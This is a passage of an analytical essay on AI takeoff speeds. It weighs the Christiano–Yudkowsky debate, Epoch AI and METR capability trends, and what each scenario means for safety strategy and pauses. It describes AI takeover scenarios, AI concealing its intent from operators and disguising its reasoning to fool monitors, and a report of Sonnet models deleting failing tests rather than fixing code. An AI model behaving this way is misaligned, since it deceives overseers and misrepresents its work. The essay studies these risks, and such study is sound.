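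But this is the probability that a rebuttal fails, not the probability of a discontinuous takeoff. Ngo described four levels of argument: the main claim that AI will improve itself very fast, the rise of humans as evidence for it, Christiano's argument against that evidence, and Ngo's own argument against Christiano's. He thought the fourth level should do little to change anyone's mind about the first, since each step adds doubt about whether the debate is still on the right subject and leaves out more of the other evidence.

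Suppose someone would give a discontinuous takeoff a 60% chance if the human comparison is sound and a 40% chance if it is not. Raising their confidence in the comparison from 50% to 85% would raise their overall estimate only from 50% to 57%.

### The record of AI progress

Two organisations have since built measures that allow a rough check on how smoothly AI improves. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

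Reasoning models are the best candidate for a simple change that developers found late. They work through a problem in writing before answering, and their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, worked best for three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and a set of mathematics tests. Reasoning models made a one-off jump on these measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

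The jump was small by AI Impacts' standard. Epoch AI gives a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model in June 2024, and 136.6 to o1-mini, which came out less than three months later. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so o1-mini arrived roughly ten months early. If the earlier trend is measured only from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate is 3 points a year and o1-mini was about two years early. Both figures are well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But a ten-year jump at 6 points a year would be 60 points, and the best score rose by only 36 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In a field moving this fast, a jump could matter a great deal without reaching the threshold.

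The faster trend has had a larger effect than the jump. Since September 2024, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year. Grace found the same combination in older technologies. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity.

It isn't certain that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that, at about the same time, developers also began using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the change in METR's series to October. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the most likely break in METR's series in April too. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*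 points out that both series could share a measurement error, and that the spacing of scores on Epoch's index depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ scores. A straight line on the index therefore need not mean steady gains in usefulness.

In METR's original series, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. Growth has therefore risen from a little over threefold a year to about sevenfold. But a recent jump would be hardest to measure on the longest tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. Metavert adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on the longest tasks illegitimate,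 and that the series lacks the newest models.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If so, reasoning models did exploit an overhang, since developers had plenty of compute they had not been using for this kind of training. But they would have used it up over two or three years rather than all at once.

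The record also offers some support for Ngo's worry about capabilities misspecification. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward the correct ones. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, models get five attempts at unusual programming problems without outside tools, and their progress did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. So far, training on what is easy to check has made progress uneven across subjects rather than producing the sudden general gain Ngo had in mind.

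Ngo made a more specific forecast in September 2021, in the debates that followed his move towards Christiano's view. AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems much less general than people had expected. He predicted that this pattern would continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. Discussing the forecast with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world ended, but he did not extend this to AI that could design nanomachinery.

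Progress in programming fits Ngo's forecast. Metavert reports that METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Yudkowsky had allowed for success in mathematics, so solving even a famous problem does not count against him. Today's leading models are not narrow in the way chess programs were, since the same models do well in both mathematics and programming. Ngo's prediction about scientific research is a better test of their disagreement, because such research could include the kind of engineering Yudkowsky ruled out.

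Yudkowsky's main argument for a discontinuous takeoff concerns AI that can improve itself, but people did most of the research behind the trends measured so far. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR's judgement was subjective and covered only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

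## What each kind of takeoff implies for safety work

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo predicted that even completely settling the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky would have "relatively few implications for AI safety work", because Christiano's continuous takeoff is already much faster than anything mainstream forecasters expect. Someone who plans for economic growth of 2 or 3% a year would have to rethink nearly everything if they accepted Christiano's view, but much less if they then moved to Yudkowsky's. Ngo therefore preferred to test both views against Hanson's.

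Ngo's longer work from September 2020, *AGI safety from first principles*, gives this some support by arguing that people would find it much easier to agree on how to handle superintelligence if AI overtook them over decades rather than weeks or months. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects it to take decades, and a few years is closer to months than to decades, so people would miss most of this benefit if either of them is right.

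Yet Christiano and Yudkowsky have drawn very different practical conclusions. Christiano wrote in 2018 that he imagined safety plans playing out in a world that AI had already thrown into turmoil. He thought his opponents imagined a world much like the present one, except that somebody was about to gain decisive power.

### Two ways to lose control

*AGI safety from first principles* describes two kinds of disaster, both involving misaligned AGIs, which pursue goals that people did not want them to have. In Christiano's version, people lose influence gradually, without any single AGI seizing the world. AGIs acquire control of companies and institutions, partly because people hand it to them, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together.

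Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe a sudden seizure of power, in which one AGI, working largely outside the wider economy, makes a decisive breakthrough, perhaps in nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking. Ngo thinks it very likely that some future technology would give a sole owner that much power. The plausibility of a sudden seizure therefore depends mainly on whether AI develops fast enough for one system to acquire such a technology alone.

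Ngo thinks the most realistic point to plan towards is when AIs become much better than humans at safety research, and he doesn't try to plan for arbitrarily intelligent AI. The goal is to make sure the AIs doing safety research are aligned, meaning they want what people want them to want, and that developers use the AIs' research to build the next generation. He lists four factors that affect whether humans stay in control: the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, limits on how developers deploy them, and political and economic coordination.

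Takeoff speed affects how well people can understand AI systems, limit their deployment and coordinate with each other. Researchers can read and change every value inside a neural network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But the brain stays the same over decades of study, and if leading AI systems change quickly, tools for understanding the old ones may soon be useless. Deployment is hard to limit because training an AGI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has trained one can run many copies. A developer could keep it on secure hardware and allow only approved actions, but Ngo expects competition to push developers to loosen such limits. Coordination depends on all these factors, and it gets harder as more developers reach the frontier.

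That last point counts against a continuous takeoff, which gives rivals time to catch up. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay added that making an AI safe probably makes it less capable. This matters more in a continuous takeoff, where an aligned AGI may have to compete with misaligned AIs that are already operating, while remaining safe itself. In a discontinuous takeoff, it only has to be capable enough to stop anyone from building a misaligned one, and its strongest opponents are human.

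Christiano agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, but he doubted that either kind would do well in the real world, which will be messier than both scenarios. He had more hope for plans that work across several simple scenarios. This may be the best defence of Ngo's claim, since such a plan doesn't depend on who is right. But the choice of plan still depends on how much people can learn and will do before AI becomes powerful enough to take over.

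### How much a warning is worth

Christiano expects people to see that AI is about to transform the world well before it can destroy them. That would give researchers time to try different approaches to safety, and policy-makers time to understand the problem and respond. But this would all happen within a few years, while everything else is changing too, so he warned that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

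Another commenter suggested measuring the available time in economic doublings as well as in years. Suppose output doubles over four years and then again in one, which would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. At today's rate of one doubling every 25 years or so, the same two doublings would take about 50 years. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up the economy, researchers might fit decades of work into those five years, but legislators negotiating a treaty would still have just the five years. Some research is also hard to speed up, because people need time to refine arguments, write textbooks and persuade one another.

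Yudkowsky doubts that warnings will lead to an adequate response. In 2021 he noted that although COVID was a fairly smooth and predictable process, governments were not scrambling to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses. He accused Christiano of imagining a world in which everyone else reacts as people in AI safety would.

He also argued that the last step may have no useful precursor. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant from its operators would expect them to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. An AI that could hide everything would act. Its behaviour would therefore change all at once, even if its ability to conceal things had improved smoothly.

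Ngo had described a similar problem in *AGI safety from first principles*. If all AIs that realise they could turn on people also realise they would fail, nobody sees any sign of trouble until one expects to succeed. But if AIs slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, that is clear evidence about what smarter ones will do. Early warning therefore depends largely on whether weak AIs try things they can't get away with.

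By 2021, Ngo had moved closer to Christiano's view and expected governments and wider society to put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID. He thought it plausible but unlikely that they would match the effort on climate change. He expected the case for action to get stronger as people found more compelling examples of misalignment, and he suggested preparing to find and publicise them. Even so, he concluded that people shouldn't count on there being enough effort for the strongest measures under discussion.

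One of those measures was an international ban on advanced AI. Yudkowsky compared the effort required to a world war, since governments would have to shut down chip factories and threaten former allies. Carl Shulman agreed that a ban would be much harder than the one on chemical weapons, but he somewhat persuaded Yudkowsky by pointing out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which includes the Dutch machine-maker ASML. The two also agreed that if ASML disappeared, the world would probably fail to replace it within two years but succeed within ten. Control over chips could therefore hold back a determined competitor for roughly two to ten years, which is about as long as the takeoff Christiano expects.

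### Experiments, theory or a halt

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed changes what safety researchers should see as their job. In a discontinuous takeoff, the danger never looks much clearer than it does now, so people who already worry about it must do most of the relevant research, and their job is to answer technical questions. In a continuous takeoff, weaker AI systems will show many of the same problems first, and companies will work on them for commercial reasons. Those who worry about catastrophe should then look for what the companies will neglect.

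Shlegeris applied this to two well-known proposals: using AI to help people evaluate other AI, and having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He had come to think that companies would do simple versions of both anyway, so the useful contribution was to work out in advance where such methods would fail.

A critic replied that companies will train AI systems to conceal problems. If people reward answers that look good, they reward hidden faults along with real improvements. Facebook can fix a news feed that annoys its users, but it has much less reason to fix harm that nobody traces back to the feed. Shlegeris thought that people would notice slight misalignment in systems they used every day, and that small catastrophes would make the larger danger more obvious. Still, the extra years in a continuous takeoff help mainly with faults that people can see, so researchers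 also need ways to look inside AI systems and find the rest.

The expected takeoff speed also affects how much effort should go into politics. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that people who expect a slower takeoff should put less effort into getting every technical detail right in advance and more into building the capacity to steer governments and companies. In a discontinuous takeoff, whoever has the first transformative AI controls the process and could do the right thing without lobbying anyone.

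In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for political preparation without assuming a jump in capabilities or recursive self-improvement. They expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if computing power stops growing. Governments would have to deal in quick succession with new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and possibly digital minds that deserve moral consideration. They could leave some of these problems to later, more capable AI, but not those that require a decision before such AI is ready. However, institutions designed today may not suit a world that has changed that much.

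A recent argument about experiments followed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and an online essay by their institute that made a similar case. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects objections from several critics who think the book's argument needs a sudden jump that it never justifies. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, objects that the book skips the period between human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He imagines humans aligning an AI slightly weaker than AGI, which then helps them align AGI, which in turn helps align its successor.

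Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress does not remove the danger, and compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. While the dragon is small, its keepers can learn from their mistakes. Once it is big enough to burn the city down, their methods have to work the first time, whether it took a day or ten years to grow.

Shlegeris answered that a disaster requires an AI that both wants to take over and can. If AIs develop the desire long before the ability, researchers can study the problem in systems too weak to succeed. If they develop the desire long after they have overtaken humans, researchers will have very capable AIs that are not plotting and can help. He saw no strong reason for the desire and the ability to emerge at about the same time, especially if progress is gradual.

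Yudkowsky expected too many things to change at once. In his illustration, 24 things differ between AIs that can't kill everyone and AIs that can. Half show up earlier by themselves, and researchers think to look for another six. The last six take them by surprise, a third of their tested solutions fail, and everyone dies. A commenter objected that two-thirds of the solutions still work, which should be plenty if they back each other up. If each solution has a two-thirds chance of holding, independently of the rest, the difference is enormous:

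| Number of solutions | Chance that all hold | Chance that at least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 96% |
| 6 | 9% | 99.9% |

The commenter's example was a set of monitors watching an AI's reasoning, any one of which could prompt people to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky's conclusion applies when the solutions address separate problems, each of which would be fatal alone. The last column is also too optimistic if one cause can defeat several safeguards at once. For example, an AI that had learned to disguise its reasoning might fool every monitor.

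Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). His first example is the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. No technician could reach it, so engineers could maintain it only by sending instructions from Earth, and the mission ended when they lost contact.

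Several people who discussed *Irretrievability* thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people will learn enough from weaker systems before the first attempt where failure is fatal. Both sides accept that there will be such an attempt and that people can learn from weaker systems before it. One commenter put this in terms of control theory, saying that a system is lost when it drifts off course faster than its controllers can correct it. A continuous takeoff helps by slowing the drift, but it doesn't help controllers who can't see the drift or whose corrections no longer affect the system.

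People who expect little from experiments have to rely more on theory, but even a correct theory may not be enough. Another commenter wrote that at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities considered the repair too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but didn't give them a display of the quantity they needed to watch. Yudkowsky doesn't think mathematics can prove an AI safe. He has put more weight on stopping development, and in April 2026 he published a post called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

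Whether a pause is worth it also depends on takeoff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that starting early with a slow takeoff was the safest course, partly because less spare computing power would have built up. One estimate from the ensuing debate is that a six-month pause would give the world six more months before takeoff but shorten takeoff itself by three, because developers would quickly catch up on three months' worth of progress once they resumed. This estimate assumes that improvements in hardware and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and that hardware keeps improving during the pause.

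On those figures, a pause loses more than it gains only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Christiano's view makes that plausible, since researchers would then have powerful AI to study and to work with. If Yudkowsky is right, the later months are worth very little, so a pause would sacrifice almost nothing. The kind of ban he described would also close chip factories, so less spare computing power would build up. He conceded that if two more years of testing would be enough, the world could get them through something less drastic than a complete shutdown.

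MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the opposite policy of improving algorithms sooner, to leave less room for a sudden burst of progress later. One reader called this reckless, because nobody knows at what point AI will begin improving itself rapidly.

### Telling the two views apart

Christiano's strategy assumes that AI will change the world visibly before it becomes powerful enough to take over. Many of the events that seem to confirm this assumption are also consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

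| Observation | Continuous takeoff | Discontinuous takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI products earn a great deal of money | Expected | Possible |
| AI systems misbehave in minor ways | Expected, and researchers learn from it | Possible, but the lessons may not carry over |
| Governments begin to regulate AI | Expected | Possible, but the rules will be too weak |
| World output doubles in four years, before it first doubles in one | Expected | Not expected |
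| AI takes over while economic growth is still ordinary | Not expected | Expected |

Only the evidence in the last two rows would clearly separate the views, and in both cases it could come too late to guide anyone's plans. Ordinary growth today is consistent with either view, because a takeoff that passes Christiano's test can begin with an unremarkable year, and Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5% a year right up to the end.

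How people respond to warnings is a more useful test, because it can begin with today's systems. In 2025 Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's Sonnet models were deleting tests that their code had failed, instead of fixing the code, and he asked where the worldwide halt was. Shlegeris replied that he had never predicted a halt, and that many people, including Yudkowsky, had foreseen this kind of cheating years earlier. As Shlegeris would expect, the problem appeared early, in systems too weak to do much harm, but developers kept building more capable models anyway, which is what Yudkowsky would expect.

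The first signs of AI improving itself may also not appear in economic output. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson advised AI companies to track whether their software is improving faster, test whether AI can complete difficult research tasks by itself, and measure how much more productive AI makes their staff. He wanted them to have outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time the warning signs appeared.

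METR's October 2026 examination of research at Anthropic was roughly this kind of monitoring, but the company's redactions kept much of the best evidence from outsiders. So even in a continuous takeoff, people inside an AI company may see the change coming well before legislators do, and governments could get much less warning than the few years Christiano expects.
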